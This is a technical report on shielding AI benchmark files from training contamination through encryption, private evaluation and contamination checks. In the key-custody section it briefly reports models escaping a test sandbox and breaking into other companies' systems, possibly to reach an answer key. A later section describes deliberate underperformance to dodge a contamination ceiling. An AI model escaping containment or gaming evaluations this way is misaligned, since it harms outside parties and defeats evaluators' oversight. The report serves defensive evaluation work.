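The theorem applies to any learning method, but it lets the observer design the data source and draw up the candidate list from which the training items come. The contents of a real test set aren't chosen to suit an attacker. Hayes and colleagues found no link between membership and extraction. Of the 1,000 items that their attack ranked highest, 713 were training items, but even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they asked the model to produce the text itself, while Levi and Dagan start with a list that already contains it.

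A trained model poses the greatest risk to encoded evaluation data when the file is private and the encoding is deterministic. An observer with access to the encoder could encode every candidate question and test whether the model has memorised each result. Most models will not have memorised the strings well enough for an observer to search millions of candidates this way. But a string that stands out as clearly as the SHA-512 hash in BLOOM would be detectable even at the strict false-positive rate such a search requires, if the losses are roughly normally distributed.

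Short answers need a much smaller search. If the observer knows a four-option multiple-choice question and the builder encoded it together with its answer letter, there are only four strings to try. If a model has memorised one of them, the observer learns the reference answer, even without seeing the file and even if the model can't decode it. With a randomised encoding, the observer can't work out which string the builder would have published for each answer, so the short list of answers doesn't help.

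## What randomised encodings change and what they cost

A builder who wants a randomised encoding can use AES-GCM, which both encrypts a text and detects changes to it. Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* describes it as the most widely used scheme of this kind, and Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007) sets out the standard for NIST. The scheme and its rules are published, but its application to test files and the calculations of its overhead there are this report's own.

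### AES-GCM step by step

The builder has one secret key and encrypts each question and each answer as a separate field.

1. Draw a random nonce of 96 bits, or 12 bytes.
2. Attach a 32-bit counter to the nonce to make blocks of 16 bytes. The counter is 2 for the first block of text, 3 for the second, and so on.
3. Encrypt each of these blocks with AES. The results form a keystream, which looks random to anyone without the key.
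4. Combine the text with the keystream using XOR, and discard any keystream left over.
5. Compute a 16-byte tag. To do this, treat the blocks of ciphertext, any unencrypted header and their lengths as the coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluate it at a secret value derived from the key. Then XOR the result with the AES encryption of the nonce with counter 1.
6. Store the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag.

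Someone with the key reads the nonce, recomputes the keystream and recovers the text. They also recompute the tag and reject the field if the tags don't match.

The question "What is the capital of Peru?" has 28 bytes, so it uses one full block of keystream and 12 bytes of the next. If it appears twice in the file, AES-GCM uses a different nonce for each copy, so AES encrypts different counter blocks and the two keystreams have no visible relation. InstaHide's outputs also differed every time, but an attacker could still tell which ones shared a source. To do the same with AES-GCM, an attacker would have to distinguish AES from a random function.

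The nonce and the tag add 28 bytes to each field. A file the size of BrowseComp has 1,266 entries with two fields each, so this adds 2,532 × 28 = 70,896 bytes, or about 71 kilobytes (95 if the builder writes everything in Base64). The questions alone take up about 750 kilobytes.

The scheme is secure only if no nonce repeats under the same key. Among q random nonces there are q(q - 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^96. With one field per item, q is 1,266 and the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 10^23. With two fields, q doubles and the chance rises to about 4 in 10^23. Dworkin allows at most 2^32 encryptions with random nonces under one key, which keeps the chance of a repeat to about 1 in 9 billion. With two fields per item, a builder could re-encrypt the whole file about 1.7 million times before reaching that limit.

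Preuß Mattsson shows that random nonces lower the scheme's security margin when many texts share a key, but this doesn't matter for a few thousand fields. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with 192-bit nonces for systems that encrypt far more data. NIST also plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which doesn't affect the 128-bit tags used here.

### When a nonce repeats

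Repeated nonces are much more likely to come from a programming mistake than from bad luck. Researchers often fix the seed of a random number generator so that others can reproduce their results. If an encryption script draws its nonces from that generator, it produces the same nonces on every run. Drawing them from the operating system's secure generator, which ignores the script's seed, avoids this mistake. McGrew's *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (2008) warns that restoring a virtual machine to an earlier state can also repeat nonces.

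If a builder encrypts last year's and this year's tests with the same key and the same nonces, entry 20 has the same keystream in both files. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream and leaves the XOR of the two texts. The XOR format without its canary has the same weakness. Someone who knows last year's question can read this year's, up to the length of the old one.

Reusing a nonce also breaks the tag. An attacker who has two fields with the same nonce can probably work out the secret value at which the scheme evaluates the polynomial, and can then forge tags. Someone hosting a copy of the file could change a reference answer from B to C without detection. Dworkin considers keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret.

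Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, specify a variant that limits the damage when a nonce repeats, so that an observer learns only whether the two texts were equal. It works much like Rogaway and Shrimpton's SIV scheme, but with a nonce. The variant also adds 28 bytes per field. It encrypts at about two thirds of AES-GCM's speed, but the difference would not be noticeable on a file this small. Gueron and colleagues still recommend random nonces, because a fixed nonce would make the scheme deterministic.

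### Lengths and swapped entries

IND-CPA doesn't cover leaks of text length, and an AES-GCM ciphertext is exactly as long as the text. A "yes" therefore takes up 31 bytes in the file and a "no" takes 30, so anyone can read a whole column of yes/no answers without the key.

The builder can prevent this by padding each text before encrypting it, for example with one marker byte followed by zeros. Padding every answer to 64 bytes makes the answer column 81 kilobytes before encryption. Questions vary more in length. Rounding each one up to a multiple of 256 bytes adds about 160 kilobytes to the file and leaves only a few distinct lengths. Padding every question to the length of the longest hides length completely, but if the longest is 2,000 bytes, the questions grow to about 2.5 megabytes in total.

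The tag protects a field's contents but not its place in the file. Someone who hosts a copy could swap the complete encrypted answers of entries 20 and 21, and both would still decrypt correctly. The builder can prevent this by putting the version, entry number and field name in the unencrypted header, which the tag also covers, so that a swapped answer fails the check. McGrew points out that the parts of a header need clear boundaries. Without them, version 1's entry 12 and version 11's entry 2 would both become "112".

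### What each observer can learn

This table compares a strong deterministic cipher, such as SIV without a varying header, with AES-GCM. The entries follow from the definitions and attacks in earlier sections, assuming that the key is secret and that the builder pads each field and encrypts it separately.

| Observer | Encoding | Text | Answers | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Either | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
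| Outsider with the file | Deterministic | Repeated entries visible | Repeated answers visible | Hidden |
| | Randomised | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Outsider with the file and encoder access | Deterministic | Observer can confirm guesses | Observer can find short answers by trial | Revealed |
| | Randomised | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Outsider with encoder access and a model that memorised the file | Deterministic | Observer can confirm guesses | Observer can find short answers by trial | Revealed |
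| | Randomised | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Model that trained on the file | Deterministic | Hidden, but the model can link repeats | Hidden, but the model can link repeats | Hidden |
| | Randomised | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Model taking the test | Either | Readable | Hidden, unless the model gets the key | Revealed for each question asked |

"Membership" here means whether a particular question is in the encoded set. With either encoding, someone who has the published file can still test whether a model memorised the strings in that file.

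### Lost matches, and how to restore some of them

Giving identical entries identical encodings helps honest users as well as attackers. With a randomised cipher, only someone with the key can find duplicate entries. If the builder encrypts the whole file afresh for each version, every string changes, so version-control software shows every entry as new. Encrypting only the changed entries avoids this, but then outsiders can also see which ones changed.

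Randomised encryption also makes it harder to filter evaluation items out of training data. A developer can search the data for the strings in the published file and remove exact copies, but this misses any copy that somebody has decrypted and encrypted again. Even under the same key, the new nonces change every string, whereas a deterministic cipher would produce the same strings. Hashed overlap checks fail for the same reason if the two parties hash their ciphertexts, so they have to hash the plain text instead.

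A builder can restore exact matching with a keyed fingerprint, a hash computed from the text and a second secret key. HMAC-SHA-256 is a standard choice. The builder can first convert the text to lower case and remove extra spaces, so that trivial changes don't prevent a match. Fingerprints of 16 bytes for 1,266 questions take about 20 kilobytes, and the chance that two different questions share one is negligible.

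Publishing the fingerprints leaks the same information as a deterministic cipher, so the file fails IND-CPA even if the items are well encrypted. The builder should keep the fingerprints in a private index or share them only with a trusted auditor. An auditor who also has the fingerprint key can check a developer's training data without receiving the test, but can also confirm guesses about its contents. Fingerprinting whole questions rather than short answers alone limits what the auditor can guess. Using a new fingerprint key for each version stops outsiders from linking versions.

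A plaintext canary string beside the encrypted fields lets developers filter out the whole file, whatever nonces the encryption used. The canary reveals that the document is a test, and which test, but nothing about individual questions. If each entry has its own permanent canary, though, the canaries show which entries return in later versions.

The builder can also include the canary in the AES-GCM header. Decryption then fails if someone has removed the canary, unless the user puts it back. The builder should also put the canary in the text before encrypting it, so that decrypted copies contain it too.

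### Who holds the key

Randomisation achieves little while the key is public, so a builder who wants more than protection from crawlers has to restrict who gets the key.

*QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, is available only to users who accept its terms, which require them to grade answers with a model they host or one whose provider guarantees not to train on the inputs. The evaluation software stores the reference answers with Fernet, a ready-made randomised encryption scheme, and decrypts them only in memory. The builders also hold back a representative set of questions, which a model must be tested on to qualify for the leaderboard.

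Every approved user is another possible source of leaks. Randomised encryption helps a little, because the builder can give each user a separately encrypted copy. If ciphertext from one of those copies turns up in training data, the builder can tell whose copy it came from. The builder can't trace a leak this way if the user posts the decrypted text.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests releasing some items after a fixed embargo, such as one evaluation cycle, and holding others back for later checks. A builder who encrypts each batch with a separate key could publish the whole file at once and release the keys on schedule. If the two groups are equally difficult, a model that does much better on released items than on held-back ones may have trained on the released items.

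Other builders keep the questions and run the evaluation themselves. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, publishes scores for every model it covers but none of its live items. Its builders plan to release 10 to 20 sample grammar questions per language that never appear in the test. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a private part that its authors run against a model the user provides. They run this part only if the model's operator gives adequate guarantees that it won't keep the data beyond temporary logs, train on it or inspect it by hand.

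The operator still receives the questions in plain text, so the arrangement depends on that promise. *TRUCE* cites a survey of published evaluations that estimated researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models this way, under terms that didn't rule out training on them.

*TRUCE* is a platform for private benchmarking, in which the tester reveals only the results. It supports five arrangements. The times and amounts of data in this table are for Llama 2 7B on a 5,153-question test.

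| Who runs the test | Who must be trusted | Time per question | Data sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's owner, through its own service | The model's owner, who sees the questions | Not measured | Not measured |
| The test's owner, with an open model | The test's owner, to score honestly | Not measured | Not measured |
| A third party with both the model and the test | The third party | 0.0530 s | 26 GB |
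| A sealed computing environment | The chip maker and the cloud provider | 0.0535 s | 26 GB |
| Both owners, with a cryptographic protocol | Each other, to follow the protocol | 12.3 s | 199,000 GB |

The sealed environment adds about 1% to the running time. With the cryptographic protocol, the whole test would take nearly 18 hours instead of five minutes, and each question would need about 39 gigabytes of traffic. Both parties also have to know the model's architecture, which a company may want to keep secret.

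In the Google pilot, Trask and colleagues used a sealed environment to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the Singaporean context. They reported that this added less than 5% to the computation. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only the small, public GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

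Before releasing the questions, the evaluator sends the chip a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report containing the nonce and hashes of the software it is running. The nonce prevents the host from passing off an old report as new. Each owner can hide parts of their own code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out.

Private benchmarking also limits how often developers can test and puts open-source contributors at a disadvantage, according to Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*.

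A key holder can also leak questions by accident. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored only a hash of each question from a restricted benchmark. But when the researchers checked their results before release, they found 5,669 matches with the benchmark's text in 198 files, because the models had repeated the questions in their written reasoning. They decided to publish only derived results and to restrict the raw answers in the same way as the benchmark.

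The tested model may obtain the decryption key. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into other companies' systems. Accounts disagree on whether the models reached an answer key. Decrypting answers only in memory, as in *QuArch*, avoids leaving decrypted files on disk but won't stop an agent that can find the decryption key. A builder should therefore keep that key and the answers on a separate scoring machine.

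### New questions from the same rule

Encryption can't hide a question from the model taking the test, but the test's builder can generate new questions at random so that having seen the old ones helps less.

Musawi and Lu designed their 2025 shift-cipher benchmark to resist contamination. They argue that such a benchmark should test well-defined abilities, keep its difficulty constant, be easy to renew, and change often enough that seeing old items gives a model no advantage. A shift cipher seems to meet these requirements, because a short program can keep producing new texts while the task stays the same.

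A weakness of this approach is that a model can benefit from having seen an encoding rule before, even if every text is new. In the experiments, GPT-4o did much better at a Caesar shift of 3, which is common on the web, than at a shift of 9. There are only 25 possible shifts, so a developer could easily train a model on all of them.

These results date from December 2024. Newer reasoning models do better, and any model that can run code can solve the whole benchmark with a few lines of Python. The method is still useful for harder tasks.

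A builder can randomise ordinary questions by changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant details. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing these changes before scoring and reporting scores for both the original and the changed questions, with a margin of error for each. If the model does worse on the changed questions by more than chance would explain, that is evidence, though not proof, that familiarity raised its original score.

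### Questions that only a model can read

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but can't train on. When a language model reads a question, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer. Software normally keeps these in a cache so that the model doesn't have to process the question again for each new word. (These keys have nothing to do with encryption keys.)

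1. The builder runs each question through a widely used "anchor" model.
2. The builder publishes the cache, together with the last token's internal state just before the final layer. The reference answer stays in plain text.
3. To test a different model, an evaluator translates the cache into that model's internal format.
4. The model continues from the cache and writes an answer without receiving the question's words.

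Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that developers can't train on such a file because ordinary training needs the tokens themselves. This is true of standard pipelines, so the format should prevent accidental training. A determined developer might still manage to train on the file, because a model that can answer from the cache also assigns a probability to the published answer, and the developer could adjust the model to raise that probability. It is unknown whether this would help the model answer the plain question.

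The format isn't randomised. If the anchor model is public, anyone can compute the cache for the Peru question and look for it in the file, so the usual membership test works. Small rounding differences between computers wouldn't prevent a match.

An observer can probably read unfamiliar questions too. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge published attacks that recover text from caches, but expect them to work poorly on many recent models. A simpler attack uses the first layer, where a token's key depends only on the token and its position. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so an observer can compute the first-layer key for each and see which one matches. A 150-token question takes fewer than five million comparisons.

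Adding noise, deleting parts of the cache or keeping the anchor model private would make this attack harder. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention all three, but they propose noise only as an optional defence and don't test how well the scheme works.

The cache is also large. They put it at 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens with Llama 2 7B, and think compression could reduce that to about 350 megabytes. At roughly four characters per token, the cache for BrowseComp's questions would take up more than 90 gigabytes uncompressed or about 650 megabytes compressed. AES-GCM would add 71 kilobytes.

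### Random answers and a known ceiling

Random choices can also help a builder detect contamination. *C²LEVA* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) inserts random sequences into some test questions before licensing and encrypting the file. Comparing these sequences with decoys can later show whether a model trained on the file. The sequences can lower a model's performance on the test, so the researchers limit how many questions they mark to keep the loss below 5%. They aim for a p-value of about 0.05, which means about one in 20 clean models would also look contaminated.

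Ishida and colleagues (2025) randomise the answers instead, so that a score above a known ceiling signals contamination. For example, a builder could ask a model to multiply 17 by 24 and then add either 0 or 1, with both allowed. Both 408 and 409 are correct, but the builder accepts only one, chosen by coin toss. A model that has never seen the answer key can't predict which one, so it averages only 50% even with perfect arithmetic.

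If a model has memorised a share m of the published answers and can solve all the other questions, its expected score is

m + (1 - m)/2 = 0.5 + m/2

On a test of 500 questions, memorising 12% of the answers raises the expected score to 56%, or 280 correct answers. A clean model would do that well only about 0.4% of the time.

This check needs only the model's score, whereas ranking a string among decoys needs the probabilities the model assigns. It works whether the model learned the answers in training or found them during the test. It also hides part of the answer from human readers, since someone who sees "409" in the file knows only that the product is 408 or 409.

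The ceiling is less useful for detecting contamination in weaker models. A model that can solve 60% of the questions scores about 30% if it is clean. It would have to memorise about 29% of the answers before its expected score passed 50%, so a good deal of contamination could go unnoticed.

Random answers also make it harder to compare models. Two models that would score 80% and 84% on an ordinary test would score 40% and 42% here, and telling them apart would take more than six times as many questions. A developer who knows about the ceiling could have its model give some wrong answers on purpose to stay below it, so the method is better at catching accidental contamination than deliberate cheating.

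## Running the game on an actual encoding

A builder can play the IND-CPA game against their own encoding before publishing a file. The classifier test in step 5 is a published method, but its application to evaluation files and the worked example at the end are derived from the definitions.

1. Write down what the observer has: the file, the key, or a way to get texts encoded. An observer with the key can read the file, so the test ends here. Base64 has no key, so everyone counts as having it.
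2. Encode one item twice and compare the results. If they match, the encoding is deterministic and fails.
3. Search the finished file for repeated ciphertexts and for entries that start the same way.
4. Compare the length of each ciphertext with the length of its text.
5. Play many rounds of the game with a trained classifier as the observer.

For step 2, the builder should also run the whole script a second time to catch nonces that repeat because of a fixed random seed. In step 3, if the cipher stores its nonce at the front of each entry, two entries with the same opening bytes probably share a nonce. A length leak in step 4 doesn't count as losing the game, but the builder may still want to pad the entries.

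In step 5, the builder picks two texts of equal length, encodes each of them thousands of times, and trains the classifier on ciphertexts labelled "text 0" or "text 1". The classifier then labels new ciphertexts, each of which counts as one round. Two very different texts work best because they make a leak easiest to see. This step is useful only for randomised encodings, since a deterministic one has already failed step 2.

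### How many rounds to play

Over n rounds, the standard error of a guesser's win rate is 0.5/√n. For a win rate of 51% to stand three standard errors above 50%,

3 × 0.5/√n = 0.01, so √n = 150 and n = 22,500

A win rate of 51% is an advantage of 0.02, and for any advantage a the same calculation gives n = 9/a².

| Win rate | Advantage | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 36 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 225 |
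| 51% | 0.02 | 22,500 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 2.25 million |
| Just above 50% | 1 in 2^55, the bound for AES | About 10^34 |

No experiment could check the bound in the last row.

Even with 22,500 rounds, the builder will about half the time miss an observer whose true win rate is 51%, because the measured rate will fall below 51% by chance. To catch that observer 98% of the time, the builder needs 62,500 rounds.

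A test meant to detect only strong attacks can use far fewer rounds. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write programs that break real ciphers. In games such as IND-CPA, a program had to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time. But a program that wins 75% of its rounds would pass less than a quarter of the time. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that separating a small advantage from luck takes many more reruns.

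### SELM: encrypting with a language model

Stevens and Su (2023), in *Memorization for Good*, built SELM, a cipher with no security proof, and tested it with classifiers. To encrypt a message, the sender trains GPT-2, a small public language model, until it outputs the message word for word.

1. The sender combines the secret key with a fresh random number. The result selects 10,000 random directions in which the model's 124 million parameters may move.
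2. The sender trains the model along these directions until it has memorised the message.
3. The ciphertext consists of 10,000 numbers, one for the distance moved in each direction, together with the random number and the prompts that start the recitation.

The receiver uses the key to find the same directions, moves the model's parameters by the same distances along them, and runs the model to reproduce the text. An eavesdropper without the key doesn't know the directions.

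Stevens and Su paired a news article with each of four other texts, all 100 tokens long. They encrypted every text 500 times, trained five kinds of classifier on 800 ciphertexts per pair, and tested them on another 200. The table shows the range of win rates when the classifiers received six summary numbers for each ciphertext, such as its average and its overall size.

| Version of SELM | Second news article | Medical abstract | Random words | Random bytes |
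|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75–77% | 59–87% | 69–86% | 100% |
| Size held near a target | 49–61% | 41–55% | 75–85% | 87–99% |
| Values held near a bell curve | 46–52% | 41–50% | 44–49% | 45–58% |

The original version leaked mainly through the ciphertext's size. Stevens and Su suggest in *SELM* that random bytes are unlike anything in GPT-2's training data, so the model has to change more to memorise them. The first fix penalised ciphertexts whose size differed from a fixed target. The second penalised any difference from a normal distribution and removed nearly all the visible leak.

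They still conclude that SELM is not semantically secure, because one classifier won 58% of its rounds against the last version. This is weak evidence, because the last version faced 40 tests, including those on the full ciphertexts. If the tests were independent, random guessing would score 58% or more in at least one of them roughly 40% of the time. But the experiment could also easily have missed an advantage of 0.1, since with only 200 rounds a classifier must win about 56.5% of them to pass the 5% significance threshold.

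Stevens and Su call everyday use of SELM irresponsible. It is also impractical, since at this setting SELM encrypts about 26 bytes a second and makes a message nearly 88 times larger.

### Neural networks against standard ciphers

Calderon, Johansson and Günlü ran a much larger test on well-known schemes in *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026). They extended a method from *Cryptanalysis via Machine Learning Based Information Theoretic Metrics* (2025) that had correctly flagged AES in electronic codebook mode and other insecure schemes.

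The networks had to tell encryptions of an all-zero text from encryptions of random texts. For most schemes, four networks were trained on 500,000 ciphertexts of each class and tested on 100,000 more of each, and the whole experiment was repeated twice with new keys. Over the three runs, that makes 600,000 test rounds per network, so a win rate of 50.2% would be about three standard errors above guessing.

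| Scheme | Win rates of the four networks |
|---|---|
| RSA without padding | 100% |
| RSA-OAEP | 49.95–49.98% |
| The encryption inside ML-KEM | 49.92–50.08% |
| AES counter mode, counter restarting every 1,000 encryptions | 82.2–99.9% |
| AES counter mode, counter restarting every 10,000 encryptions | 53.8–98.2% |
| RC4 | 50.12–50.16% |

RSA is a public-key scheme that is deterministic unless the sender adds random padding, and OAEP is a standard way to add it. The perfect score on unpadded RSA was easy to get because RSA raises the message to a power, which leaves zero unchanged, so the all-zero text encrypts to zeros.

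RC4 is an old cipher with a slightly biased output. Calderon and colleagues used 30 million test rounds for it, so an excess of only 0.12 percentage points is about 13 standard errors above guessing.

When the AES counter restarts every 1,000 encryptions, the all-zero text has only 1,000 possible ciphertexts, and the networks learned to recognise them. A standard statistical check on single ciphertexts scored about 50%, because each one looks random by itself. The search for repeated ciphertexts in step 3 would show a builder this fault at once, without a network.

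The researchers also encrypted texts with two ciphers in succession and ran 90 tests on the ciphertexts. One network won 50.18% of its rounds, a result that luck alone would produce in about 1 test in 220. That would pass a 1% threshold, but one such result among 90 tests is about what chance predicts. They therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests, and no result passed.

The paper concludes that the schemes with security proofs behaved as the proofs predict, and that networks are a practical way to flag faulty schemes. It also states that a negative result does not prove security.

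### Why a score of 50% settles so little

A scheme satisfies IND-CPA only if no practical observer can reliably win the game, so one observer who wins reliably within the rules is enough to show that the scheme fails. A classifier's score of 50% shows only that this classifier, with that training data, did no better than chance.

In the SELM experiment, one of the five classifiers labels a ciphertext by finding the most similar ones in its training data. When given the full ciphertexts from the original version, it won 50% of its rounds on all four pairs. When given the six summary numbers instead, it won every round against random bytes, so the full ciphertexts had contained a leak that it missed.

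Calderon and colleagues also tested unpadded RSA. They showed neural networks a plain text next to an RSA ciphertext that encrypted either the same text or a different one, and the networks' accuracy stayed at 50%. Anyone with the public key could encrypt the plain text, compare the result with the ciphertext, and be right practically every time, but the networks had neither the key nor access to the encoder.

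In *NeuralCPA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their network access to the encoder but did not let it resubmit the two candidate texts. The network submitted slightly altered versions instead and picked the one whose ciphertext looked related to the challenge. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten steps. Against a version with two steps, the network won every game, but with three steps it won only 52.4%. Human cryptographers do far better. The best known attack on five steps takes about 65,000 operations, according to Fluri and colleagues.

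General tests of randomness have the same limitation. NIST publishes a well-known suite of these tests, but NIST (2022) decided to revise the suite's documentation to reject its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators.

Cryptographers therefore rely on proofs from stated assumptions. The proof for AES in counter mode shows how to turn any observer who wins the game, including ones nobody has thought of, into a method for telling AES from a random function. If no such method exists, no observer can win. Cryptographers assume that none exists, and researchers test this assumption by attacking AES directly, usually in weakened forms.

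AI models now take part in this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack on weakened AES. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, notes that the attack reaches seven of the ten steps and poses no threat to the full cipher. He thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports new methods for attacking ML-KEM with a quantum computer, though they would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Scores of 50% on ML-KEM did not indicate that such methods existed.

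Proofs can also contain mistakes. The designers of KINDI, a public-key scheme, had published a proof that it resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 found a false step in the proof and used the error to recover the secret key. Faulty code was a more common problem. Models broke 14 full-strength schemes that had no known fast attack, in ten cases by exploiting a bug in the designers' own program. A builder is therefore best off with a proven scheme from an established library, and can use the five steps to look for mistakes in their own script.

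### One test set under three encodings

Suppose a builder has 500 short geography questions. Forty start with "What is the capital of", and the Peru question appears twice by mistake, as entries 17 and 340. The observer has the encoded file and can submit questions to a web form that encodes them, but the builder has not given them a key.

The builder tries Base64, then MMBrowseComp's XOR format with one secret canary for the whole file, and finally AES-GCM with random nonces.

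| Check | Base64 | XOR with a shared key | AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru question encoded twice | Same string | Same string | Different strings |
| Entries 17 and 340 | Match | Match | Differ |
| The 40 "capital" questions | Same first 31 characters | Same first 31 characters | No shared opening |
| Length of each question | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Rounds won | All | All | 11,312 of 22,500 |
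| Verdict | Fails | Fails | No fault found |

**Base64.** The Peru question becomes `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBQZXJ1Pw==` every time. The test could have ended at step 1, because anyone can decode the file.

XOR with a shared key makes the strings unreadable, but the observer still wins every round with the repeat query. The observer can also recover the 32-byte key through the web form by submitting 32 copies of the letter a, decoding the Base64, and XORing the result with the same 32 letters. That key decrypts all 500 questions.

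A classifier test would have missed this weakness if its builder had drawn a new canary for every round and shown the classifier one encoded question of 28 bytes. The key would then be longer than the question and used only once, so it would work like a one-time pad, and no practical classifier would noticeably beat 50%. The weakness comes from reusing the key, so the test has to reuse it as the file does.

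With AES-GCM, all the nonces differ, including those from a second run of the script. A classifier trained on the Peru and Cuba questions wins 11,312 rounds. Guessing would win 11,250 on average, with a standard error of 75, so the result is well within the range of chance. The true win rate could still be nearly 51%, and a better classifier might win more often. The builder can accept the encoding because AES-GCM has a security proof and the checks found no mistake in the script, but should still pad the questions if their lengths matter.
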